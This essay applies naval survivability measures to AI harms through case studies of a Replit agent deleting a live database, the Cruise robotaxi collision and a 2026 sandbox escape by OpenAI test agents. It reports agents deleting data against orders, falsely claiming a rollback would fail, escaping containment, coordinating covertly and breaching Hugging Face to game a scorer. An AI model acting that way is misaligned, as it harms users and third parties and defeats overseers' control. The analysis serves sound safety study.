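# Susceptibility, vulnerability and recoverability as measures of AI harm, and how much weight recovery deserves

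## The three military measures of survivability

Survivability is the ability of a warship, aircraft or military vehicle to get through an attack and keep operating. Naval designers split it into three measures. Susceptibility is the chance that a weapon hits the ship, vulnerability is how much damage the hit causes, and recoverability is how likely the crew is to restore what was damaged, and how fully and quickly. The same measures can be applied to harm from artificial intelligence (AI) by asking how likely a harmful event is to reach a particular person, company or institution, how badly it hurts them, and whether anyone can repair the harm afterwards. Some harms are common but easy to reverse, while others are unlikely but permanent, and a planner with a limited budget has to decide how far a good chance of recovery can substitute for prevention. Few writers on AI use the naval terms,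 so applying them to AI cases takes some interpretation, and it helps to understand the naval version first.

### Definitions and formulas

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, examined the survivability of a class of small, fast warships. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2015) defines susceptibility as the degree to which enemy weapons can target and engage a ship. A navy can lower it with tactics, decoys, a smaller radar signature, and guns that shoot down the incoming missile. Vulnerability concerns the initial damage, and whether the ship can go on with its main tasks in spite of it. Recoverability covers the emergency work that comes next: containing the damage, keeping the ship afloat, holding down casualties and restoring the lost capabilities. (The threats GAO had in mind were not only weapons; they included computer intrusion.)

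*SURVIVE*, Schofield's 2009 description of warship-assessment software from the British company QinetiQ, expresses all three measures as probabilities. Susceptibility is the chance of a hit, vulnerability is the chance of losing mission capability given a hit, and recoverability is the chance of restoring that capability by making repairs or rerouting systems.

GAO describes vulnerability as a measure of the ability to withstand damage, which, read literally, would make the toughest ship the most vulnerable. *Comparison between different survivability measures on a generic frigate* (Liwång and Jonsson, 2015) instead defines it as an inability to resist damage, and the arithmetic works only with this definition. High susceptibility and vulnerability are bad, and high recoverability is good.

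Leaving recovery out, Liwång and Jonsson write the chance of survival as

P(survive) = 1 − P(hit) × P(damage given hit)

and with recovery included as

P(survive) = 1 − P(hit) × P(damage given hit) × (1 − P(recovery)).

The last factor is the chance that repair fails, since only then does the damage count as a loss.

Suppose that a weapon has a 0.2 chance of hitting a ship, that a hit has a 0.5 chance of disabling it, and that the crew has a 0.4 chance of repairing the damage. The chance of a disabling hit is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so without any recovery the ship survives with probability 0.9. Repair fails with probability 0.6, so the possibility of repair lowers the chance of loss to 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and raises the chance of survival to 0.94. The 0.94 combines three outcomes. In 80 encounters out of 100 the weapon misses, in 10 it hits without disabling the ship, and in 4 it disables the ship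 and the crew repairs it. The formula treats these outcomes as the same, although they are different for the people on board.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is conditional on the events before it. P(recovery) has to be the chance of repairing the kind of damage that such a hit causes, so it can't be estimated from a crew's record of repairing minor faults. Designers also can't always change one factor without affecting the others. Liwång and Jonsson give the example of moving a ship's engines apart so that a single hit is less likely to stop both. This reduces vulnerability, but the ship probably has to be larger to fit the new layout, and a larger ship may give a stronger radar echo, which raises susceptibility.

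Some authors don't treat recoverability as a separate measure. *Advanced Damage Stability Assessment for Surface Combatants*, by Boulougouris, Winnie and Papanikolaou, uses only susceptibility and vulnerability, with the shorter formula from a 1994 article by Ball and Calvano. Other authors include recovery in vulnerability, which need not change the answer. If "damage" means damage that the crew fails to repair, the middle factor in the example becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and 0.2 × 0.3 is again 0.06. But the combined factor doesn't show whether the figure is due to a strong hull or good repair parties, and a navy that wants to improve it would spend its money differently in the two cases.

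### Which measure comes first

Boulougouris and colleagues infer from the shorter formula that susceptibility and vulnerability matter equally. They report that some navies instead concentrated on avoiding hits, reasoning that their ships would very seldom be hit and accepting that any ship that was hit would be out of action. Most of the simulations behind such designs assumed that one hit would finish a small ship and that two would sink a larger one. In terms of the formula, these navies set P(damage given hit) to 1, so they could improve survivability only by reducing P(hit). Boulougouris and colleagues object that near a coast even the stealthiest ship is exposed to cheap, irregular attacks, and that an analyst who treats damage as simply pass or fail cannot really measure survivability.

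Relying on avoidance makes more sense for some platforms than for others. Submarines and aircraft depend mainly on not being detected or targeted, and may sacrifice some toughness to achieve this. A main battle tank carries heavy armour because its designers expect it to be hit. Designers of modern surface warships, such as frigates, tend to balance all three measures.

A navy can also change how it uses a ship instead of modifying the ship itself. GAO found that the US Navy did this with the Littoral Combat Ship, rewriting its plans so that the ship would be sent into danger less often. This can make up for weaknesses without expensive refitting, but it makes the ship less useful, and better-armed ships may have to leave other work to guard it.

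In *Naval Autonomous Surface Vehicle Recoverability*, a 2023 paper from the UK Ministry of Defence and the engineering firm BMT, Bartlet and Savage report that many people think uncrewed vessels don't need recoverability because they are cheap and carry nobody. They accept that this may be right for small craft. But a large vessel is expensive, and once disabled it can drift into shipping lanes, pollute the water, or be taken by a foreign navy along with its sensitive equipment. Another ship may also have to abandon its mission to tow it. Part of the case for recovery is therefore preventing harm and disruption to others, which the vessel's price does not reflect.

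### What counts as damage, and by when

P(damage given hit) can be calculated only once damage has been defined. Naval authors call the loss of a function a "kill" and grade kills by how much the ship loses. Boulougouris and colleagues use four grades. In a system kill, one of the ship's systems fails. In a mission area kill, the ship loses a whole capability, such as air defence. In a mobility kill, it can no longer move or steer. In a total kill, it sinks or capsizes, or fire forces the crew to abandon it. The requirements for the Littoral Combat Ship, as GAO describes them, instead specify what the ship should still be able to do after hits of increasing severity. It should be able to continue its main mission after the least severe, leave the battle under its own power after more severe ones, and let the crew abandon it in good order after the most severe.

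Liwång and Jonsson quantify such levels. Their lowest level requires half the pumps, half the life rafts and three quarters of the crew, which is enough to rescue people and prevent complete loss. The next adds half of the propulsion, rudder capacity and electric power, so that the ship can still move. Self-defence is the level above that, and the highest is continued fighting, which requires all of the ship's command and communications systems, among other things.

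They then simulated attacks on a generic 137-metre frigate in four versions, each with a different internal layout or armour. The weapons were an anti-ship missile, a rocket-propelled grenade and a 30-round machine-gun salvo. The machine gun best shows why the level matters, because the salvo would seem harmless if sinking were the only measure. Its chance of sinking the frigate was below 0.01, too small to show up in the results. But the chance that it would take away the ship's ability to defend itself was more than twice the chance that it would stop the ship manoeuvring.

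The comparison is more reliable than the individual numbers. When Liwång and Jonsson changed only their assumption about where along the hull a missile strikes, the estimated chance of sinking rose as much as ninefold for one version of the ship, and they advise against giving much weight to any single figure. Probabilities of harm from AI systems are unlikely to be more reliable, since the ship estimates were for a steel hull of known dimensions and a weapon of known size.

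A recovery probability also has no definite meaning without a deadline. Liwång and Jonsson note that recoverability generally has to refer to the time available. Their simulations record the state of the ship ten seconds after the hit, when a fire has not spread and the crew has repaired nothing, so P(recovery) is practically zero. With a shipyard and a couple of years, it may be close to one for the same ship with the same damage, provided that the ship stays afloat long enough to reach the shipyard.

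The deadline for recovery depends on the ship's task. In the software that Schofield describes, the user sets a "command aim", such as keeping aircraft flying for two hours and then keeping full propulsion for another two. At each time step, the program looks for a way to maintain that aim with the surviving crew and equipment, through firefighting, rerouted power or replacement parts. If it finds none, the simulated crew abandons ship. Bartlet and Savage also refer to restoring partial or full capability "within specified timescales", and add that the vessel should manage mostly with what it has on board. A tow from another vessel is classed separately, as external assistance.

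Their scheme has seven such headings, or "pillars". Two of them, containment and prosecution (fighting the fire or flood directly), could equally be counted as ways of limiting damage. Vulnerability usually seems to cover what the designer built in, and recoverability what happens after the hit. For example, a bulkhead that holds back water lowers vulnerability, while the sailors who shore it up when it starts to give are part of recoverability.

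### USS *Samuel B. Roberts*

On 14 April 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the American frigate USS *Samuel B. Roberts* was crossing a part of the Persian Gulf that coalition minesweepers had already swept. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's official history, *Samuel B. Roberts III (FFG-58)*, a lookout spotted three mines ahead. The captain, Paul Rinn, sent the crew to battle stations, ordered the men below decks to come up, and tried to back out along the ship's own wake. At 4.49 p.m. the frigate struck another mine, which was too deep to see.

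The explosion blew a 21-foot hole in the hull, shook the main engines from their mountings and severely wounded ten sailors. According to Cox (2019), in *When Heritage Meets Initiative*, it also broke the keel and flooded two main compartments, and flooding a third would have sunk the ship. *Mine Strike!*, an online account, describes fires on four decks and water already entering that third compartment. Over the next several hours the crew, all of whom survived, restored electricity, held the cracked superstructure together with cables, stopped the flooding and put out the fire. At one point Rinn told them to stop fighting the fire because he believed the water from the hoses was sinking the ship.

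Whether the frigate "recovered" depends on the level of recovery and the deadline. It took hours to escape a total kill and eighteen months to recover fully. While the crew was still controlling the damage, the ship locked its fire-control radar onto an Iranian patrol aircraft, which then flew off. A converted tug towed the ship into Dubai on 17 April, and a heavy-lift vessel later carried it to a dry dock in Maine. It returned to service on 16 October 1989.

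The crew had prepared much of the recovery beforehand. Rinn had drilled his men relentlessly in damage control, and Brad Peniston, who wrote a book about the ship, estimates in a HistoryNet article that 90 per cent of the life-saving decisions were made in the weeks, months and years before the explosion. The order to bring the men up from below kept them away from the blast, which is damage limitation. It also left more of them fit to fight the fire and the flooding, which Cox thinks quite likely saved the ship.

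Cox also writes that every computer model run after the event had the frigate sinking. Taken at face value, this puts P(recovery) near zero. Either the crew beat very long odds or the models left out something that a well-drilled crew can do, and one ship isn't enough evidence to tell which. Cox directs the Navy's history command and tells the story as a lesson for sailors, so this ship shouldn't be treated as a random sample of those that have hit mines.

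In May 1987 an Iraqi missile had struck another frigate, USS *Stark*, in the same gulf and killed 37 sailors. The *Stark*'s crew also saved their ship. If survival means staying afloat, the formula gives the *Stark* and the *Samuel B. Roberts* the same score.

Interim harm is harm that people suffer between the hit and the recovery, and that recovery does not undo. On the *Samuel B. Roberts* it included burns and other wounds to ten men, and eighteen months without the ship. On the *Stark* it included 37 deaths. "Interim" refers to when the harm happens, and the harm itself can last forever. Permanent harm is what remains if recovery fails, which here would have been a sunken frigate and any deaths from the sinking. Schofield's software makes a related distinction for equipment. It classes each damaged item as beyond repair, repairable or merely degraded, and a repairable item is unusable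 until it is repaired.

In the worked example, the crew repairs the damage in 4 encounters out of 100 and fails to repair it in 6. Raising P(recovery) from 0.4 to 1 would reduce the 6 to zero, but all 10 encounters would still involve interim harm, and recovery would not undo injuries suffered in the meantime. A high chance of recovery therefore protects people much better against some harms than others, depending on how much of the total harm they suffer before recovery.

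### The Replit deletion

A small incident from July 2025 shows how the measures carry over to AI. Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent, which writes and runs programs from instructions in ordinary language. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reported his complaint that the agent had deleted a database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. Fortune (2025) reported that this production, or live, database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. A code freeze was in force at the time, so nothing in the live system should have changed.

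Fortune's report does not use the naval terms. One way to apply them is to treat SaaStr's project on Replit, including its data, as the target, and the agent's running of the destructive command as the hit. The freeze and Lemkin's instructions were the barriers against the hit, and neither stopped it. Whatever form the freeze took, it evidently did not remove the agent's ability to delete things. Instructions lower susceptibility only to the extent that the agent reliably follows them.

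Vulnerability was high because an agent doing development work could reach the live data. Software teams commonly keep a separate development copy, where mistakes do little harm, but here the error affected the live records. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible.

Replit's quick-start documentation, which The Stack quoted, already described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint that reverses database changes along with everything else. But the agent had generated a reply to Lemkin stating that a rollback would not work in this case, and he seems to have believed it for a while. He then tried the rollback anyway and recovered the data, which Vanlightly calls lucky in *Remediation*, a post on what happens after AI goes wrong.

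Accounts differ on how complete the recovery was. Fortune reports that Lemkin was able to recover the data, while the summary on the *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, describes significant data loss. Both may be right, because a rollback of the documented kind also discards all work done after the checkpoint. Fortune's report is based on Lemkin's own account and is probably more reliable on the main point, that the records were not permanently lost.

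The false statement about the rollback did no further damage to the database. It reduced only recoverability, by delaying the one step that would restore the data. If Lemkin had gone on believing it, a reversible loss might have become permanent. Bartlet and Savage put situational awareness first among their seven pillars, meaning that the people in command know what is broken and what still works. A false report that the pumps had failed would reduce a frigate's recoverability in the same way. Lemkin later told Fortune that even with what he now knew, the same things would still have happened, but he would have challenged the agent's answer. Challenging it would have improved recoverability without changing susceptibility. The interim harm was modest compared with the naval cases: some time without the records, the work of getting them back, and a good deal of lost trust in the product.

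Masad announced three changes, and each falls under a different measure. A planning-only mode is prevention, because it lets the user discuss the project with the agent without putting live code at risk. Automatic separation of the development and production databases is damage limitation, because a harmful command would then destroy only a working copy. Better rollback tools raise recoverability. This sorting depends on the choice of target, however. If the target is the production database rather than the whole project, separation counts as prevention, because it keeps a harmful command from reaching that database.

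## The Cruise robotaxi collision of 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just thrown into its path. The taxi stopped briefly, then drove on with her underneath. The incident is one of the AI harms closest to the naval case, because a heavy object struck a body at a known speed and a programmed response to the damage followed.

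Cruise (2024) published the fullest account, which consists of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise commissioned both, and Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from the two reports and drew safety lessons from them. He recommends assuming that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

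### What happened

At about 9.29 p.m., the empty robotaxi was waiting at a red light, to the right of a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She took 2.6 seconds to cross the robotaxi's lane. The robotaxi accelerated throughout, because its software predicted that she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path. The Nissan hit her, carried her on its hood and roof, and threw her to the right, and its driver fled.

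Exponent reconstructed the next few seconds from the robotaxi's camera and sensor data. Times in the table are measured from the robotaxi's first contact with the pedestrian.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
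| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | slowing |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It moves off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software registers a wheel problem and commands a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The robotaxi stood still for only about a twentieth of a second before moving again. Exponent traced the second movement mainly to the software misidentifying where the impact had occurred. Just before contact, the car's lidar (laser sensors that measure distance) could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software placed her at the side of the car instead of in front. The car would have made an emergency stop and stayed put after a frontal collision of this kind, but its response to a side collision was to pull over to the outermost lane. It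 was already in that lane, but a map error mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not classify the spot as a place to stop.

Exponent found no broken hardware and no software fault in the narrow sense. The software had lost track of the pedestrian as a person, but that did not affect this decision, because after a collision it treated any small object as a person. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

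A check on the car's own condition ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the movement, so one wheel turned out of step with the others, and the mismatch triggered the stop. Without the check, according to Koopman, the robotaxi might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

### The three measures

The naval terms do not appear in any of these documents. A natural way to apply them is to treat the pedestrian as the target and the robotaxi's first contact with her as the hit. The Nissan is then part of the reason she was in danger.

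Pedestrians in general apparently had low susceptibility. Quinn Emanuel describes this as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in over five million miles. But one injury in five million miles is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one per million miles to one per 200 million. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, also had reasons for concern beyond this crash. When it opened an investigation that October, it had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and had found two more reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

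Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian completely if it had issued a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so the car would have had to respond instantly. Human drivers need 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react even to a hazard they expect, and Exponent concluded that a reasonable driver would probably have hit her too.

Koopman objects that the danger was visible earlier. Almost two seconds before the Nissan struck the pedestrian, the software's predicted paths for the two were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. Exponent's summary suggests that the robotaxi might have hit her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. The robotaxi had 2.9 seconds from that impact and needed little more than one to stop. Koopman seems to be right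 that prevention was feasible, at least for a machine whose makers promote its fast reactions.

The pedestrian had no protection, so her vulnerability depended on the car's speed and on what the car did after hitting her. Exponent notes that braking earlier could have softened the impact, even if it was too late to avoid her. An emergency stop after the impact would have prevented the car from dragging her.

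Her recoverability depended mostly on other people. A bystander called 911, and dispatchers were alerted within about two minutes. Emergency crews were on the scene within eight minutes, asking Cruise's remote staff to keep the car still while they freed her. Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, and thinks the company was lucky that a bystander did.

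### A recovery routine that added to the injury

Cruise had programmed the pullover to bring the car to a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that this industry term suggests more safety than it provides, because it means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the company's post-collision manoeuvres as a way to minimise "safety risks and other disruption". Pulling over is a recovery action for the traffic behind, but it further injures a person under the car.

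The California Department of Motor Vehicles found in its *Order of Suspension* (2023) that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury", but Koopman considers it beyond doubt that it made her injuries severely worse. A contractor at the scene reported blood and pieces of skin two to three car lengths from where the robotaxi finally stopped. The harm done by the dragging is hard to separate from that done by the Nissan and the first impact, but it was almost certainly not small.

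The naval formula cannot represent a recovery attempt that causes further harm, because the worst outcome it allows is that the attempt has no effect. Yet the fire hoses on the *Samuel B. Roberts* may have posed the same problem. To include such harm, an analyst has to add it to the damage or treat the recovery action as a second hit with its own probability.

Suppose that pulling over after a collision prevents one unit of harm on average by clearing the lane, but causes 1,000 units if a person is under the car. The car should then pull over automatically only if the chance that someone is underneath is below about 1 in 1,000. After a collision with something that might be a person, the chance is surely higher than that. Waiting would also have meant only a short delay, since Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, though it was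 already pulling over by then.

Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote help is justified after any detected collision, even under public pressure to keep traffic moving. He suspects this pressure influenced the design, because Cruise had faced heavy criticism for robotaxis that stalled and blocked streets. The documents don't establish this, but it would explain why a company might programme a car to move so soon after hitting something.

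### Whose recovery?

The pedestrian survived with serious injuries. In a statement in January 2024, almost four months after the collision, Cruise still expressed hope for her "ongoing recovery", but her progress is much less well documented than the car's.

The fleet was easier to repair. Cruise paused its driverless service on 26 October, and within about five weeks of the collision it had recalled the software on 950 vehicles and written an update. According to the recall report, a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise installed it on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the others before they drove without a human again. The update corrected how the cars behaved after a collision, which in naval terms is damage limitation. It left open whether they took enough care around pedestrians, which NHTSA was investigating.

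Cruise did not recover. The DMV suspended its permits for driverless service and driverless testing on 24 October, with "no set time" for the suspension to end, according to California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). By May 2025, Cruise had left the robotaxi business, according to an NBC 6 report on another operator.

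Much of this followed from what Cruise told the authorities. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. The DMV says the video it saw that day ended at the first stop and that nobody mentioned any further movement. It received the full footage ten days later. Quinn Emanuel found that staff had probably tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection and then kept quiet about the part the regulators might have missed. It judged that the evidence did not establish intent to mislead.

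Later events put that judgement in doubt. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise had to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty, and it amended its reports on four other crashes to add missing details. The Justice Department then charged Cruise with providing a false record to NHTSA with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. According to Claims Journal (2024), Cruise admitted submitting a false report and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement.

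Koopman thinks this failure to disclose, more than the collision, was arguably the main reason the service had to shut down. However, one of the DMV's two grounds for the suspension was that the cars were not safe for public operation. Full disclosure might have shortened the suspension without preventing it.

The three recoveries differed because each required something different. Engineers could write one correction and copy it to every car. The pedestrian's injuries had to heal. The company had to regain the trust of regulators, which it had damaged by its own conduct after the crash. An assessment of the fleet alone would rate this harm as highly recoverable.

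### Practice since the collision

Another robotaxi company, Zoox, faced a similar hazard on 8 May 2025. According to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a person on an electric scooter ran into one of its stationary robotaxis in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi then began to move, because at very low speeds its software could lose track of somebody lying next to the car. It did not touch the rider, who had minor injuries from the fall. Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles, reported the incident to NHTSA the next day, and had new software on all 270 affected vehicles by 21 May, when service resumed. The report also describes a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, much as Koopman recommends. The quick return to service fits the view that openness helps a company recover, but regulators also had far less reason to intervene because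 the injuries were minor.

Stopping to wait for a human can also be dangerous. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to go. The robotaxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a surge of requests created a backlog, and cars stood in the road waiting for answers.

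City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some accounts report this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, but one car can stop several times. People had to retrieve more than 60 of the cars by hand. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for emergency crews, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

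If the target is the city's emergency service, each blocked vehicle was a hit caused by the cars' cautious fallback. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles nationwide, or one for every 43. That may be enough when cars run into trouble at different times, but a power cut makes them all request help at the same time, much as one hit can stop two adjacent engines. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

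Waymo eventually paused its service and told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves. This cleared the streets but could not undo the ambulance's 40-minute delay. The company has since updated its software so that cars cross dark junctions more decisively during an outage, which should reduce the number of requests. It also says it has improved staffing for major incidents, but at the March hearing its representatives would not give numbers or commit to linking the city's "avoid the area" notices to Waymo's software.

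Some of this is now required by law. From 1 July 2026, a 2024 California law, AB 1777, requires operators to let emergency crews reach a human by phone within 30 seconds. SFCTA notes that the law also covers geofences, electronic boundaries that keep robotaxis away from an emergency scene. Federal rules are less advanced. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that Zoox recalled the software on 105 vehicles to add smoke detection after one of its robotaxis braked and stopped in heavy smoke near a fire. NHTSA said at the time that it aimed to finish broader competency standards for autonomous vehicles before President Trump's current term ends.

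## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had instructed them to do this. Unlike the Cruise collision, which was over in nine seconds and had witnesses, the intrusion lasted for days, and OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until a week after Hugging Face had stopped it.

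Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents they were, and *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which gives a detailed timeline, on 27 July. OpenAI later released a technical report on the break-in.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, provide the most independent evidence. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could remove non-public details from their text. They had to leave much of the reading to AI tools they call "often-unreliable". They did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its repairs, so the evidence on detection and recovery comes mostly from the two companies' own accounts.

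### From the test environment to Hugging Face

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can find and exploit software flaws in a practice target. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its public products and relied on an isolated environment to contain the models. The agents could still install software from a shared package store. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

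OpenAI had several warnings. By late May, agents working on other tasks were leaving messages for one another in the package store and had used it to reach the internet. An internal team saw some of this. On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it.

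On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic put the store out of action. OpenAI then found the intrusion, took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaws it had found. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the company believed it had solved the problem. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board using a different method.

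Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 10 July, one agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. On 11 July, agents exploited flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets and obtained confidential information from its live systems. In less than 13 hours, they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

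Accounts of the motive differ. Hugging Face inferred that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI's report describes the same aim. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so they could get a passing score on impossible tasks. Hugging Face had only the traces of the agents' actions, while Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI had that reasoning too, so differences in access don't fully explain the disagreement.

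### What the agents reached and what the companies rebuilt

According to OpenAI, its agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary, which describes a much smaller effect on customers. According to that summary, the agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and read some records of search queries, but did not affect any other models, datasets or packages that customers use.

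The accounts seem to conflict over the source code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's timeline, reports no unauthorised changes to the code, while OpenAI says that agents modified a private repository and proposed a change that nobody merged. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach recommends describing access, modification and publication separately. He writes that Hugging Face found no unauthorised software change that shipped, which is compatible with both accounts.

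Hugging Face's security team cut off the intruders' network access on 13 July, and the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC that day. By then the attack was already shrinking. Many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish, so it is unclear how much longer the intrusion would have lasted if the team had done nothing.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. As a precaution, it also began replacing other credentials and advised its users to replace theirs. Mexico Business News' *OpenAI AI Breached Four More Online Services* reports that Hugging Face had to rebuild roughly a third of its infrastructure, a figure that does not appear in Hugging Face's disclosure.

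OpenAI also had to repair its own systems. On 20 July, its staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also began fully rebuilding a compromised group of servers, along with its database and storage. OpenAI later removed the package store from the research environment, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the unreleased research model behind most of the attack.

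### Applying the three measures

Neither company analyses the break-in in naval terms. On the simplest reading, the target was Hugging Face's live systems and private data, and the hit was the moment on 11 July when one of those systems first leaked confidential information.

Hugging Face was susceptible partly because its business requires it to process files that strangers upload. Its susceptibility also depended on how many agents OpenAI launched. If each of 20,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 0.86, even if no agent helps another. If the agents share a message board, hundreds can follow once one has succeeded.

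OpenAI later found that the instructions it gives agents in its public products can make them more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during this test. That is a large gain in prevention, but a 100-fold reduction applied evenly to the 700 attackers would still leave seven, and all the others had got the 14 credentials through a single agent's discovery.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the suit treats OpenAI's practices as a public nuisance and asks a judge to order changes and make the company give up any profits from those practices. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that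 every major AI lab has identified.

OpenAI's own report gives California some support. In May, OpenAI's agents had already used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in unrelated work, and it is unclear from the report whether anyone responsible for security knew about this at the time. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) adds that the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments. The same problem arises between the two companies, since OpenAI controlled much of Hugging Face's susceptibility but Hugging Face suffered the damage.

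Vulnerability was high in one respect. noze reports that a configuration error had given one shared credential far more rights than it needed, and the agents stole it and gained administrator access to several groups of servers at once. Yet the damage was small compared with the access, which seems to be mainly because of what the agents were looking for. An intruder with the same access who wanted to sell customers' data, or to plant malicious code in widely used software, could probably have done much more harm. P(damage given hit) therefore depends on the intruder's aims as well as on Hugging Face's systems.

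The service itself had high recoverability within a week. By 16 July, five days after the attack, the company reported that it had removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines. The known interim harm was mostly emergency work by its staff and users' effort to replace their credentials.

### An intruder that adapts

Each of the naval factors is strictly conditional on the one before it. An analyst can often estimate them separately for a mine or a missile without much error, but separate estimates can be badly wrong for an intruder that chooses its next step.

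Suppose one intruder in ten is highly capable, with a 0.9 chance of getting in, then a 0.9 chance of doing serious damage, then a 0.9 chance of defeating the recovery. For all other intruders, each of these chances is 1 in 90. Averaged over all intruders, each chance is 0.1, and multiplying the three averages gives a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanent loss. The true chance is about 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 1 in 14. The formula is still correct, but P(damage given hit) has to be averaged over only the intruders who got in, nine out of ten of whom are highly capable.

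That example assumes intruders never learn. In July the agents shared what they found, so the chance that a given barrier would hold fell as the attack went on. They also got around the repair OpenAI made on 5 and 6 July within two days. An estimate of susceptibility based on the repaired flaws would have been out of date almost as soon as the tests resumed.

OpenAI's remedy is several overlapping but independent controls for prevention, detection and mitigation, so that a group of agents would have to defeat all of them at once. Independence is difficult to achieve. The package store supplied the agents' software, carried their messages and gave them a route to the internet, so its compromise weakened several barriers. OpenAI also warns that agents may attack the controls themselves.

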